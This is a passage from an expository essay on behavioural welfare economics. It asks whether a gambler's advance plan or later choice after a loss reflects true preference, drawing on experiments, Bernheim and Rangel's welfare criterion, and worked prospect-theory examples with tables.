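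Regret is a better argument against chasing losses all night than against chasing a single loss, but even then the reason to stop may not depend on the original plan. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing never hurts, but the person must stop while there is time to finish the memo, and any reasonable stopping point will do, whether or not it was planned. A gambler could similarly have a reason to quit before losing the rent money without having any reason to quit at the first loss.

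### Which principle people actually give up

Experimenters have studied whether people count past risks. In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) examined the common ratio effect, a common departure from expected utility theory in which people who prefer a sure prize to a likely larger one switch to the larger one when both chances shrink by the same factor. Anyone who switches must violate at least one of the four principles they tested, which include separability and timing independence. Timing independence requires people to make the same decision whether they commit before a chance event or choose after it. Participants playing for real money violated this principle by treating commitments differently from later choices, as the three-bet gambler does. The common ratio effect was fairly weak in this sample, which limits what the study can show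 about people who depart strongly from expected utility theory.

Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, also rejected timing independence, after asking 40 students to bid for the right to play out gambles. The students bid an average of £4.51 for a gamble that let them choose after the first chance event, and £2.42 for one with the same possible results that made them choose before it. This gap looks like a dislike of being tied to a plan, but some of it may come from how Hey and Paradiso presented the planned version. The students bid £3.92 for a version that offered a choice between two simple lotteries at the start, which commits them just as early.

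*Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010) tested Machina's idea more directly. Some participants chose between a certain £8 and an 80 per cent chance of £14. Others faced the same choice only if they first survived a three in four risk of leaving with nothing. Someone who counts that earlier risk would choose as if between a 25 per cent chance of £8 and a 20 per cent chance of £14, and should be more willing than the first group to try for the £14. But 56 per cent of the first group took the gamble, compared with 50 per cent of those who had survived the earlier risk, a difference well within chance. Only 4 of the 144 people who made a choice mentioned the past when explaining it.

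The participants were not simply expected utility maximisers. In hypothetical questions, 53 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of £12 to a certain £8, and 88 per cent preferred a 4 per cent chance of £12 to a 5 per cent chance of £8. *Are bygones bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2005), an earlier version of the study, also reports that halving the chances changed nothing. The real choices cut the chances to a quarter, so the shift that Machina's rule predicts there could be smaller than the hypothetical answers suggest.

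People like these show little sign of having preferences about the whole evening once part of it is over, so it is hard to call a later bet a mistake in applying those preferences. But everyone who reached the choice had just been lucky, and none had lost any money. The experiment did not test whether people who have just lost a bet still count the chance they had of winning it.

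## The case for the choice made in the moment

If gamblers judge only what can still happen, as the participants in the experiment by Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer seemed to, it is unclear why an earlier preference should overrule their current one. Defenders of the later choice say it should not, because the gambler has now lost $10 and felt what that is like, which they could only imagine when they made the plan. The gambler choosing now is also the one who has to live with the result.

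The case for the choice made in the moment is that people appreciate a reward properly only then, a view Bernheim set beside the case for choosing in advance. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) explain that an analyst who accepts this view removes the earlier choice from the welfare-relevant domain, the set of choices that count as evidence of what is good for the person. An analyst who worries about self-control removes the later one. Bernheim and Rangel think patterns of choice cannot settle this dispute, since both analysts are looking at the same pattern. They keep both choices and rank one option above another only where the choices never conflict. Anyone who favors the later choice needs a reason beyond the fact that the gambler departed from the plan.

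### Living with the result

One possible argument is that people experience the outcome of a gamble, not its probability. A gambler who is $30 down the next morning feels a loss of $30, however much weight they gave that outcome beforehand. We can therefore compare options by how their final results feel on average, using the true probabilities.

By this measure, both of the three-bet gambler's reversals of the plan slightly improve the average result. After a first win, leaving is worth 1 and playing on as planned is worth 0.960. After a first loss, leaving as planned is worth −1.500, while playing on, including the last bet the gambler does not expect to make, is worth −1.440.

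The differences are small, however, and come entirely from diminishing sensitivity. If α is 1, leaving and playing on are exactly equal in both cases. The comparison also assumes that the next morning the gambler still measures gains and losses from the money they brought in, though they may well have a new starting point by then. The measure also amounts to setting δ to 1, and with that value the gambler would have stayed at home.

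### What the gambler actually chose

Economists who follow the standard theory of revealed preference infer what people want from what they choose over the available alternatives. Bernheim and Rangel defend a version of this in which choices are a good guide "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". A plan that nobody enforces is not a choice in this sense. At the door, the three-bet gambler can only go in or stay out. They go in, bet again at −1 and bet again at −2, and these choices are consistent because each is between different options. The gambler gives up nothing by planning to leave after a loss, and the plan may be mostly wishful.

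This argument works only while the plan remains an intention. In experiments by Heimer and colleagues, some participants set limits on gains and losses that they could not change later. Setting those limits was as much a choice as placing a bet, so an analyst who respects choices has to respect that one too.

### Plans that change because something else has changed

A person can also revise a plan without being inconsistent. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, worked out when an analyst can rule out consistency. In their model, a person ranks some options in advance and again after learning something the analyst cannot see, such as how hungry they are. A consistent person first ranks the options by their average value over all the states they might be in, then by their value in the state they turn out to be in.

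Strack and Taubinsky apply this to an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which about half the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead but only 20 per cent did so on the day. Suppose that each person has a 20 per cent chance of feeling overfull on the day, in which case the healthy snack is worth 5 more to them than the unhealthy one. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is worth 1 more. Someone who does not know in advance how they will feel expects the healthy snack to be worth 0.2 more, so they choose it. If 38 per cent of people do not know and the rest do, about 50 per cent choose the healthy snack in advance and 20 per cent on the day. Everyone who switches moves to the unhealthy snack, even though nobody's preferences are inconsistent.

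A gambler could abandon a plan in the same way. Suppose that after a first loss they have a 60 per cent chance of feeling ready for another bet, which would then be worth 1 more to them than leaving, and a 40 per cent chance of feeling shaken, which would make it worth 3 less. Before they start, they expect another bet to be worth 0.6 less than leaving, so they plan to leave after a first loss. If they lose and feel ready, they play on, and they are right to do so.

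Strack and Taubinsky prove that this kind of explanation is very hard to rule out. They consider options along a line, such as amounts to bet, where the person always has one favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it. If the analyst knows the full advance ranking, the only pattern that rules out a consistent person is a pair of options whose order is reversed every time. They know of no study of revised choices that has found this pattern. In the published paper, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) conclude that such studies need stronger assumptions than researchers had perhaps appreciated.

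The three-bet gambler shows this pattern. Their values of α, λ and δ never change, so they play on after every first loss. Changing tastes cannot explain a reversal that happens every time. Real gamblers vary more, so changing tastes could still explain their reversals.

Strack and Taubinsky also suggest asking for prices as well as choices, which can detect inconsistency in people whose preferences vary. Suppose someone would pay $1 in advance to have the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, they would pay $1 to have the unhealthy snack 80 per cent of the time and $5 to have the healthy one the rest of the time. The healthy snack is then worth only 20 cents more to them on average, not $1, so they are inconsistent. Gamblers could similarly name a price for the right to bet again after a loss, once before they start and once after losing. The comparison works only if the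 money is worth the same to them at both times. A payment due a year later would probably meet this condition if the gambler had lost $10, but perhaps not if they had lost their rent money.

### News about the coin and news about oneself

Traders have more reason than gamblers to change their plans, because they may learn something new from a falling price. Someone who planned to sell a currency after a 10 per cent fall may learn why it is falling and decide that it will recover. Heimer and colleagues accept that their brokerage data don't allow a clean test, partly because traders may be unsure what returns to expect. They also point out that traders held half of the positions for less than 3.6 hours, which leaves little time for news to arrive.

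A gambler learns nothing of this kind from a fair coin, so they can only learn about themselves, for example, that betting is more fun than they expected or that losing is worse.

People's tastes seem to shift a good deal from one occasion to the next. Strack and Taubinsky cite a study of food choices by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, who measured on two occasions how far people switched towards less healthy food. Stable differences between people explained only 4 to 11 per cent of the variation. Passing states could explain much of the rest, but the study looked at changes over days, whereas two bets may be only a minute or so apart.

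### How a loss feels

Andrade and Iyer studied reversals of betting plans over about a minute in *Dynamic Inconsistencies in Gambling and the Role of Feelings* (2007), published in 2009 as *Planned versus actual betting in sequential gambles*. In their first experiment, 135 students could bet up to 50 chips, worth 10 cents each, on each of two fair gambles. The students practised first and could see the odds on the screen. They then decided how much to bet on the first gamble, and how much to bet on the second after a win and after a loss. Andrade and Iyer told them that these decisions were final, which gave them reason to plan seriously. Just before each bet, they reminded the students of the plan and unexpectedly let them change it.

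The students barely changed the first bet, which averaged 25.4 chips in the plan and 25.0 in practice. This counts against the idea that people plan carelessly until real money is at stake. Those who won the first gamble also kept to their plans on average. Those who lost had planned to bet an average of 19.3 chips next but bet 25.9. Of the losers who changed their plans, 97 per cent raised the bet. But most students did not change their plans, so by Strack and Taubinsky's criterion the reversals alone do not rule out changing tastes.

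A gambler might discover at the table that betting is fun, which would be an innocent reason to change a plan. Andrade and Iyer tested this by having students report their excitement and anxiety while they waited for each result. In the third experiment, losers' anxiety during the second gamble averaged 42, while their excitement averaged 25. In the second experiment, students who had raised their bets tended to feel more anxious than those who had cut them. The losers do not seem to have been betting for excitement.

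Andrade and Iyer attribute losers' larger-than-planned bets to the hot-cold empathy gap, meaning that people in a calm state underestimate how a strong feeling will affect them. In the second experiment, where the odds slightly favoured the house, they told half the students to make sure that feelings from the first gamble did not influence the next bet. Losers who received this instruction had planned to bet 18.8 chips and bet 19.9, a difference that could easily be chance. Losers who did not receive it had planned to bet 19.3 and bet 23.3. Losers bet more than planned in all three experiments, but the evidence that the instruction reduced this effect is weaker, because it is only marginally significant.

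In *Study: Gamblers Who Lose Bet More*, Andrade told Live Science of losing gamblers that the "resulting negative emotion makes them overreact". The experiments support the claim that the emotion causes the extra betting, but whether the losers overreacted is a separate judgement. People would also order less lunch if told to ignore their hunger, and that wouldn't show that they usually order too much. Andrade and Iyer worded the instruction to ignore feelings as they did because some losers might see nothing wrong with betting more to get rid of a bad feeling.

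Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of what a person is choosing, because it affects how good a meal is no matter who orders it. A gambler's distress after a loss is similar, since it would still be there if someone else decided on the next bet. On this reading, the gambler was judging the same situation when planning and when at the table, a second bet made while upset, but had to imagine being upset when planning.

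The gamblers underestimated how bad losing would feel. In the third experiment, 104 students predicted how they would feel after the first result, on a scale from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). Winners predicted 79.9 and reported 78.8, but losers predicted 39.1 and reported 31.1. Among the losers who then bet more than planned, 68 per cent had underestimated how bad they would feel. This is the best evidence that gamblers know something in the moment that they did not know when planning. It also weakens the explanation that their tastes change, because Strack and Taubinsky's consistent person may be surprised on a given day but has to be right on average.

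An error in the plan does not make the later bet right, though. The correction is to ask what the planner would have decided with an accurate forecast. Suppose the three-bet gambler plans with a λ of 1.5, but losing in fact hurts 1.8 times as much as winning pleases. Before the first bet, using the accurate figure raises the advantage of leaving after a first loss over the recovery plan from 0.268 to 0.330. After the loss, it raises the advantage of playing on over leaving from 0.578 to 0.640. A better forecast therefore widens the disagreement between the plan and the later choice, and if λ is above about 1.87, the gambler does not go in at all. The result might differ if the distress were a separate, short-lived feeling and not a stronger aversion to the loss itself, but such a feeling is a poor reason to risk a lasting loss of money.

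### Going in on a false forecast

The naive gambler enters the casino wrongly expecting to leave after a first loss. Entering is also a choice made in the moment with real money at stake, but it shows only that they prefer the evening they planned to staying at home. It does not show that they prefer the evening they will actually have to staying at home.

This may be true of many gamblers. Barberis attributes the popularity of casinos partly to naivety. In his model of a casino with five bets, a naive gambler enters for some combinations of α, λ and δ. In more than half of those combinations, the gambler would have stayed out if they had correctly forecast their own behaviour. That proportion need not match the proportion of real gamblers who would have stayed out.

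Anyone who treats every choice made in the moment as authoritative has to treat the decision to enter the casino the same way. They then approve each step of an evening that the gambler would have paid to avoid when standing at the door. If they disregard the decision to enter because it rests on a mistake, they have to check whether the later choices rest on the same mistake. The three-bet gambler's later choices do not.

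| Decision | Value if the gambler's forecast is right | Value given what they will really do | Value of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go in | 0.129 | −0.636 | 0 |
| Leave after a first win | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.846 |
| Bet again after a first loss | −0.922 | −1.270 | −1.500 |
| Bet again after two losses | −2.476 | −2.476 | −2.898 |

If the gambler correctly forecast their own later conduct, they would change only the decision to go in. After a first loss, they wrongly expect to stop if the next bet loses too, but they would play on even if they knew they wouldn't stop. The last bet involves no such forecast, because no decisions follow it. A defender of the later choice therefore has a principled way to respect the bets without respecting the decision to go in.

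The defence weakens as the number of remaining bets grows. The gambler who can make one-cent bets for as long as they like plays on at 1 cent down only because they expect to stop if they lose another cent. If they keep replacing that plan and never stop, they will eventually lose everything they brought. If they brought $10, they value that loss at about −2,250, compared with −2.25 for leaving at 1 cent down. Their bets rest on the same false forecast as their decision to enter, so anyone who discounts that decision for this reason must also discount nearly every bet that follows.

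## The case for counting both choices

Defenders of either the plan or the later choice have to justify discounting the other, even though the gambler made both knowing the odds. Bernheim and Rangel count both choices, and their 2009 framework lets an analyst draw conclusions from the two together.

### Options and frames

In this framework, a choice situation consists of a set of options and a frame. The frame is any feature of how or when a person chooses that may change the choice without changing what each option gives them, such as the order of a list or an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand. An analyst who leaves a situation out of the welfare-relevant domain should say so and give a reason.

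One could instead treat the time of choice as part of the option. The gambler would then choose "leaving after a loss, decided by me at the door" and later reject "leaving after a loss, decided by me at the table", which would be consistent because the options are different. Bernheim and Rangel object that neither choice could then guide anyone else. An outsider who acts for the gambler chooses "leaving, decided by the outsider", which the gambler has never accepted or refused. An outsider who has to give someone a red or green car can ask which they would pick, because the colour stays the same whoever decides. The time of choice refers to the person choosing, so it changes when someone else takes over, and Bernheim and Rangel therefore treat it as a frame rather than part of the option.

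Gambling adds a complication because the odds change between the two moments. At the door, leaving after a first loss is one branch of a gamble, but once the bet has lost, leaving means a certain −1. If we describe options as gambles over final totals, the three-bet gambler never contradicts themselves, since they rank such gambles by the same formula all evening. By that formula, the recovery plan is always worth more than a certain −1, so the choice in the moment alone would show what they truly prefer.

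The gambler's plan and later choice conflict only if we describe an option by what the gambler ends up with for each way the coins can fall. "Leave if the first coin loses" is then the same option before and after the toss. Bernheim and Rangel's framework permits other descriptions, but their test of what changes when someone else decides favours this one. A person who goes home $10 down has lost the same money whether they decided to leave before or after the coin landed. Someone who still thinks the toss changes the option is arguing that past risks no longer count.

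### Ranking options that no choice contradicts

Option x ranks unambiguously above option y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available in the welfare-relevant domain. If the person chooses consistently and is unaffected by framing, P* is the ordinary ranking that economists infer from choices. Otherwise, P* includes only the comparisons that no choice contradicts.

P* never ranks options in a circle, provided we know or can predict what the person would choose from all of those options together. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a, and the person were offered all three. They could not choose b while a was available, c while b was available, or a while c was available. They would have to choose nothing, but Bernheim and Rangel assume that people choose something from every finite set of options. Bouacida and Martin (2017), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral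 Welfare Economics*, used grocery records that did not cover every set, and P* ranked options in a circle for 21 per cent of the shoppers.

P* also never overrules a choice within the domain. It ranks x above y only if the person would never pick y when x is available, so if they pick y from some set, nothing else in that set can rank above y. Bernheim and Rangel call an option a weak welfare optimum if nothing available ranks above it, so everything a person chooses within the domain is one. They also prove that any ranking that puts x above y where P* does not must overrule some choice, because there is a situation in the domain where the person would choose y with x available.

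These results apply to gambles as well as groceries. They require only that the gambler would choose something from any finite set of strategies, and a binding choice at the door meets that condition. They do not guarantee that a best strategy exists in a casino that never closes.

Each situation the analyst adds to the domain can only remove rankings from P*. If every situation counts, the naive gambler's entry stops P* from ranking staying at home above the evening that follows, and the sophisticated gambler's refusal to enter stops it from ranking the plan above staying at home. Yet if offered a straight choice at the door, the gambler would choose the plan over staying at home, and staying at home over the evening that follows.

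One ground Bernheim and Rangel suggest for leaving a situation out is a failure to process information, which includes wrongly forecasting what a choice will lead to. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, though they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. The naive gambler's decision to go in belongs with such cases, but the bet after a first loss does not, because it needs no false forecast.

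Bernheim and Rangel's other main ground for dropping a choice is coherence. An analyst can keep the choices a person settles at one moment and drop those they make in stages, with aims that conflict from one stage to the next. This excludes the naive gambler's entry and the sophisticated gambler's refusal, but keeps the plan and the choice after a loss, because each is settled at one moment. They admit that coherence is hard to define in general, because any behaviour is coherent if the analyst looks at a small enough part of it.

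### What later selves cannot choose

The multiple-selves Pareto criterion, which O'Donoghue and Rabin passed over in favour of the long-run one, also requires agreement, but among the person's selves at different moments. Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 3 shows that this criterion coincides with P* if the person chooses in each frame as if maximising some utility function and every set of options can come up in every frame. An experiment that shows people an arbitrary number before they choose can meet both conditions, since the experimenter can put any number next to any set of options.

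Casino gambling cannot meet the condition about sets of options, because someone who has lost the first bet can no longer choose whether to go in, or what to do after winning it. Impatient people likewise can no longer choose what to do with money they have already spent. An analyst who applies the Pareto criterion anyway has to assume what later selves prefer among options they could never choose.

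Those assumptions can decide the result. At the door, the three-bet gambler would choose staying at home over the evening they will actually have. A gambler who has just won the first bet and is leaving with $10 is presumably glad to have come. If that preference counted, the criterion would rank neither option above the other. But nobody can offer the winner the choice of having stayed at home, so the preference plays no part in P*. Among choices settled at one moment, staying at home ranks above the evening the gambler actually has.

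Asheim (2008), in *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis*, changes the Pareto criterion so that it compares strategies at every point where the person might have to decide, not only at the points they actually reach. Each comparison is then between two ways of continuing from the same past. Asheim uses this criterion to show that, in a model of procrastination, people who partly fail to foresee their own impatience are worse off for it. The three-bet casino gives a similar result. The naive and sophisticated gamblers would act alike at every point inside the casino, so the sophisticated strategy is better by 0.636 at the door and no worse anywhere else. The test cannot rank the plan against the gambler's actual play, because the gambler prefers the plan at the door and the actual play after a loss.

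Every self can sometimes agree that the original plan was better than what happened. *Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2014) gives the example of a tree whose fruit tastes twice as good if the owner waits one period before picking it. With β at 0.4, the owner always picks too early. With only two decision points, the first self prefers picking early to having everyone wait. With three or more, every self prefers always waiting to what actually happens, because each gives up one early fruit but gains from the patience of all the later selves.

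Leaving a casino brings no such return. The three-bet gambler who follows the plan goes home after a first loss, and no later restraint makes up for it. At that point, even their actual play is worth more to them than leaving. Preferences before and during play can agree when the actual play is bad enough. The naive gambler with unlimited one-cent bets ends up losing everything, and at every point, from the casino door onward, they would choose stopping immediately over never stopping. Caliendo and Findley leave naive people out of their analysis because it is unclear whether to judge them by the future they expect or the one they get. That difficulty does not arise for choices settled at one moment, because the gambler compares stopping now with never stopping and has nothing to forecast.

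### Why the first moment governs, and when it stops

Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 11 applies the model of impatient spending to a person who divides a fixed sum over time and earns interest on what they save. When only choices settled at one moment count, a spending plan is a welfare optimum if and only if it is the one the person likes best at the first moment.

The proof relies on the fact that only the person at the first moment can choose between plans that differ in first-period spending, because that money is gone by the next moment. If a plan is not the favourite at the first moment, some other plan is better from that moment's point of view. If the two plans spend the same amount in the first period, a tiny change to the better plan's first-period spending makes them differ while keeping it better. No later choice can then contradict the first, so the better plan ranks unambiguously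 above the other.

The later selves lose because they never get to choose. Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 12 shows that the plans that survive the restriction are exactly those that survive the Pareto criterion whatever later selves think about the past. Choices cannot reveal those opinions because, as Bernheim explains, an analyst could add any attitude towards past spending to a later self's preferences and predict the same behaviour. Theorem 11 is therefore weak support for the idea that people see more clearly at the start. Gul and Pesendorfer, whom Caliendo and Findley quote, object that judging welfare by the first self's preferences has "the planner forever guarding the perceived interests of the nonexistent former selves".

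Neither theorem covers a casino, where the first decision is only whether to go in, but the same result holds in the three-bet case, which is small enough to check by hand. The door is the only point where the gambler can choose between staying out and playing, so staying out ranks above every way of playing that has a negative value there. Only two ways of playing have a positive value, the plan (0.129) and a variant that also takes the last bet after a win and a loss (0.100). The gambler prefers the plan to the variant wherever both are available, and the plan also ranks above staying out, so it is the only welfare optimum.

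This result no longer holds if loss aversion, λ, falls slightly from 1.5 to 1.45. At the door, the strategy of quitting at the first loss or after two wins is then worth 0.005 instead of −0.013, so staying out no longer ranks above it. The full plan is worth 0.147, but it does not rank above this strategy either, because a gambler who is two wins up would rather stop. There are then two optima, and only one is the gambler's favourite at the door. A general version of Theorem 11 for casinos would therefore need extra conditions, and Theorem 12 would need a new proof that deals with opinions about branches the coin flips did not reach as well as opinions about the past.

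Even in the model of impatient spending, the first moment takes priority over later ones only temporarily. In a footnote to Theorem 11, Bernheim and Rangel point out that once a later moment arrives, the original plan remains optimal among the options still open, but others become optimal too. The same thing happens in the casino after a first loss. Staying out, which ranked above every strategy that involves playing on, is no longer available, and the gambler has five ways to continue. The table ranks them from best (1) to worst (5). The ranking at the door assumes that the gambler would have kept to the plan after a win, but it is the same if they would have left.

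| After a first loss | Rank at the door | Rank one bet down | Another way that ranks above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 | 5 | none |
| Bet once more, then leave | 2 | 2 | none |
| Bet again, and take the last bet only if back to even (the recovery plan) | 3 | 1 | none |
| Bet again, and take the last bet only if 2 down (what the gambler really does) | 4 | 4 | the recovery plan |
| Take both remaining bets | 5 | 3 | bet once more, then leave |

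Leaving and playing on are therefore both welfare optima, provided that playing on means the recovery plan or one more bet. The gambler's choices give an outsider no grounds to overrule either. The way the gambler will really play is not an optimum under the same ranking, because they would choose the recovery plan over it both at the door and one bet down.

That last verdict has an odd basis. The gambler would break the recovery plan whether they won or lost the next bet, but these objections never count against it, because the plan differs from their actual play on both branches and someone on one branch cannot choose what happens on the other. Under the Pareto criterion, the objection of the gambler who is two down would count, and the recovery plan and the actual play would be left unranked.

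P* can also rank x above y and y above z without ranking x above z. The plan ranks above staying out, and staying out ranks above a mixed strategy of keeping to the plan after a win and following the recovery plan after a loss. But the plan does not rank above the mixed strategy, because someone who has just lost would choose the recovery plan over leaving. An analyst can still use P* to rule out bad options, because it never ranks options in a circle, but cannot always combine two of its rankings to infer a third.

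### When the criterion gives no ranking

The obvious objection to P* is that it leaves options unranked just where people want guidance. Gamblers, their families and regulators want to know whether someone who has just lost should stop, but P* ranks neither stopping nor continuing above the other. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare (2025)* traces this to P*'s strict requirement, under which a single contrary choice blocks a ranking.

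Bernheim and Rangel reply that an unranked pair reflects a real conflict in the person's choices. Their example is a shopper who picks strawberry jam over any one other flavour but buys nothing when the shop has thirty. These choices alone could support either the conclusion that strawberry is best, because it beats every alternative in a simple comparison, or that buying nothing is best, because the shopper did so when offered the full range. An analyst who picks one conclusion adds a judgement that the shopper never made.

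Bernheim later gave the reply a more practical form. Suppose a person values an object at between $3 and $5, depending on the frame. The analyst can conclude that owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to them without settling on a single figure.

We can do the same for the three-bet gambler, taking $10 as the stake. After losing the first bet, the gambler finds the recovery plan as good as going home about $6 down. Leaving means going home $10 down, so someone would have to pay them about $4 to leave. When planning at the door, they find the recovery plan after a first loss as bad as leaving about $15.40 down, so they would accept a charge of up to about $5.40 for leaving. Leaving therefore ranks unambiguously above the recovery plan if the gambler is paid more than about $4 to leave, and unambiguously below it if leaving costs them more than about $5.40. Between those amounts, the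 criterion doesn't rank the two options.

The width of this range depends on how much the gambler's choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, as a person's choices approach those of someone with a single consistent ranking, the criterion approaches the standard one. For the three-bet gambler, the two dollar figures would be the same if δ were 1. In some ordinary choice data, P* also leaves little unranked. Bouacida and Martin found that, among students who chose inconsistently between payment plans, it left an average of about 1.3 options per set.

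The alternative is to build a model of how the person decides and infer their true preferences from it. This always gives a ranking, but the ranking depends on the model. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice (2026)* notes that for several such models, even a record of choices from every possible set of options fits more than one version. These versions can have different implications for what is good for the person. An analyst could treat the gambler's preferences at the door or those at the table as the true ones, and no record of bets would show which is right.

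This reply is more useful against rival theories than to someone who has to act. A casino must either take the next bet or refuse it. If the two options are unranked, the gambler's plan takes effect when they have set a binding limit, and their choice in the moment takes effect when they haven't. Someone who follows P* will find no reason to interfere in either case. That position is coherent, but in practice it favours whichever arrangement is already in place, and Bernheim and Rangel's argument gives no reason to prefer one arrangement to the other. Asking the gambler which arrangement they would choose only adds another choice to the domain.

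### Weighing the selves instead

Another approach is to drop unanimity and let a strong preference at one moment outweigh a weak one at another. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes something like this in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He argues that a person whose values change over time should decide by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Pettigrew focuses on large changes, such as becoming a parent, but the method would apply equally to two moments in one evening.

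Let p be the weight on the gambler's preferences at the door and 1 − p the weight on their preferences after a first loss. At the door, leaving is better than the recovery plan by 0.268, and after the loss it is worse by 0.578. Leaving after the loss is better overall if 0.268p is greater than 0.578(1 − p), which means p must be above about 0.68. With equal weights, the gambler should play on.

These numbers are not in a common unit, however. A loss that has already happened counts for more than one that is still only possible, so a difference of 0.1 in value corresponds to more money at the door than after the loss. Measured in dollars, the preference for leaving is worth about $5.40 and the preference for playing on about $4. Leaving then wins whenever p is above about 0.43, so equal weights now favour leaving, even though the gambler is the same in both calculations.

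A weight inferred from the gambler's behaviour shows only which preference the gambler acted on, but an analyst who wants to judge the result needs to know how much each preference should count. For example, Bernheim describes a reading of the impatience model in which a patient planner bargains with a doer who cares only about the present, and β is the planner's bargaining weight. By that measure, the three-bet gambler's plan has no weight, because the gambler acts on the later preference whenever the two conflict.

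Deciding by majority among a person's choices is also difficult. Some economists defend the long-run criterion with a rule that follows the choice a person usually makes and disregards the exceptions. Bernheim and Rangel object that an analyst can multiply frames, the conditions under which a choice is made, at will, so the count depends on how finely the analyst divides them. Counting how often the person meets each kind of situation might give a different answer from counting moments. People may also choose best in a rare frame.

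The same problem arises with weights. If every minute of reflection counts as a self, a gambler who thinks for ten minutes before the next bet has more selves after the loss than one who bets straight away, so the weighted average moves further towards playing on.

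## The case that neither choice shows a true preference

A unanimity rule and a weighted average both use the gambler's two choices as evidence of what they want. Some economists think both choices are poor evidence, because the same distortions affect the plan and the later bet. They think the true preference is whatever remains once an analyst removes those distortions. Other economists agree that neither choice shows a true preference, but they think none exists.

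### Removing the distortions

Kahneman and Tversky developed prospect theory to predict what people choose, but they did not think people should choose that way. They called departures from expected utility theory "normatively unacceptable", as Sugden (2024) recalls in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, and argued that people would normally correct them when they could.

*Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) turns this attitude into a procedure for professionals who have to decide for a client they cannot question, such as a physician with an unconscious patient. The physician may have a survey in which the patient chose between gambles over states of health, but some of the answers contradict each other. If the patient were awake, the physician could point out the contradictions and ask again. Since the patient is unconscious, the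 physician instead fits cumulative prospect theory to the answers to estimate the patient's value function, loss aversion and probability weights. The physician then drops the loss aversion and the weights, and uses the value function to pick the treatment with the highest average value at the true probabilities.

For the three-bet gambler, dropping the weights means setting δ to 1, and dropping loss aversion means setting λ to 1. The table shows the results. The last row is for an analyst who also makes the value function linear by setting α to 1.

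| What the analyst removes | Value of the plan | Value of what the gambler really does | Best course at the door | Best course after a first loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | −0.270 | −0.220 | Stay out | Play on |
| Weighting and loss aversion | −0.020 | 0.020 | Go in | Play on |
| Weighting, loss aversion and curvature | 0 | 0 | No difference | No difference |

With only the weights removed, the gambler should stay at home. With loss aversion removed too, the plan is still slightly worse than staying at home, but leaving after a first win and playing on after a first loss, as the naive gambler does, is slightly better. No other way of playing is worth more, so the corrected gambler should go in and play this way.

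This happens because the gambler still counts from the money they brought in, and the value function still curves in opposite directions for gains and losses. After a first loss, stopping is worth −1 and one more bet is worth −0.966. Thoma notes in *Merely Means Paternalist?* (2023) that the procedure removes loss aversion and weighting but can leave other effects of the reference point. An analyst who also considers those a distortion could apply one curve of diminishing sensitivity to the gambler's total wealth. The gambler should then refuse every fair bet and, if already gambling, stop whether they are ahead or behind.

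The procedure's results therefore depend on what the analyst counts as a distortion. Bleichrodt and colleagues would keep loss aversion if a person had real reasons to mind a loss more than they would enjoy an equal gain, and remove only the part that depends on the problem's wording. Whether the three-bet gambler should go in depends on which kind of loss aversion they have, and as Thoma points out, choices alone rarely show which kind it is.

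### Whether the correction respects the gambler's goals

A defender of the correction can say that it leaves people's goals alone and only improves how they pursue them. Bernheim separates direct judgements, which concern things people value for their own sake, from indirect judgements, which concern how to get those things. His example is Norma, who prefers apples to pears but picks a red box containing a pear over a yellow box containing an apple. Giving her the yellow box overrules her choice but respects her taste. Likewise, the correction treats the gambler's value function as a taste and the probability weights as a mistake about how to satisfy it.

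Thoma argues that the comparison fails even if people ought to obey expected utility theory. Suppose the Cookie Monster values every cookie equally, however many he has had. Offered 47 cookies for certain or an even chance of 0 or 100, he takes the 47. He would take the gamble only if the certain number were below 45. His cousin values cookies in the same way but would take the gamble over any certain number below 50. Neither seems irrational, and both can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory. If two people can rationally take different risks for the same goal, an analyst who makes the Cookie Monster choose like his cousin is not correcting a mistake.

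Bleichrodt and colleagues' procedure has a similar effect on the three-bet gambler. The gambler would pay about $1 to avoid a single fair $10 bet, but after full correction they don't care whether they take it. Some of the caution that the procedure removes may be an attitude to risk that the gambler would keep on reflection. Thoma thinks it very unlikely that everyone would be risk-neutral if they made no mistakes, since people's attitudes to risk vary so much.

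Some people also care about the gamble itself, perhaps because they enjoy the suspense or want a good chance of not losing anything. Such a person could make the same choices as someone who cares only about money. An analyst would then give both the same value function, which would leave out part of what the first person wants. However, Thoma cites a few studies in which value functions estimated with prospect theory agree with people's direct ratings of how much they like outcomes. At least one covered only simple gambles with two possible gains, so it cannot show whether the agreement extends to losses.

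Thoma suggests that an analyst who must correct people's choices should use the expected utility model that departs least from those choices. For the three-bet gambler, the result depends on which choices the analyst fits. A model with δ at 1, λ at 1.02 and α unchanged fits all of them. Under this model, the gambler is correct to refuse a single bet, accept the offer of three, leave after a win and play on after a loss.

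To fit the gambler's rankings at the door, an analyst needs different values. If winning 1 is worth 1 and losing 1 is worth −1.5, then winning 3 has to be worth more than 5, and losing 2 has to hurt more than twice as much as losing 1. With those values, the gambler should keep to the plan. No expected utility model fits both the plan and the choices in the moment, because people who follow the theory have no reason to reverse a plan when they learn nothing new. The smallest correction therefore keeps whichever choice the analyst started from and changes the other.

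### The rational agent inside

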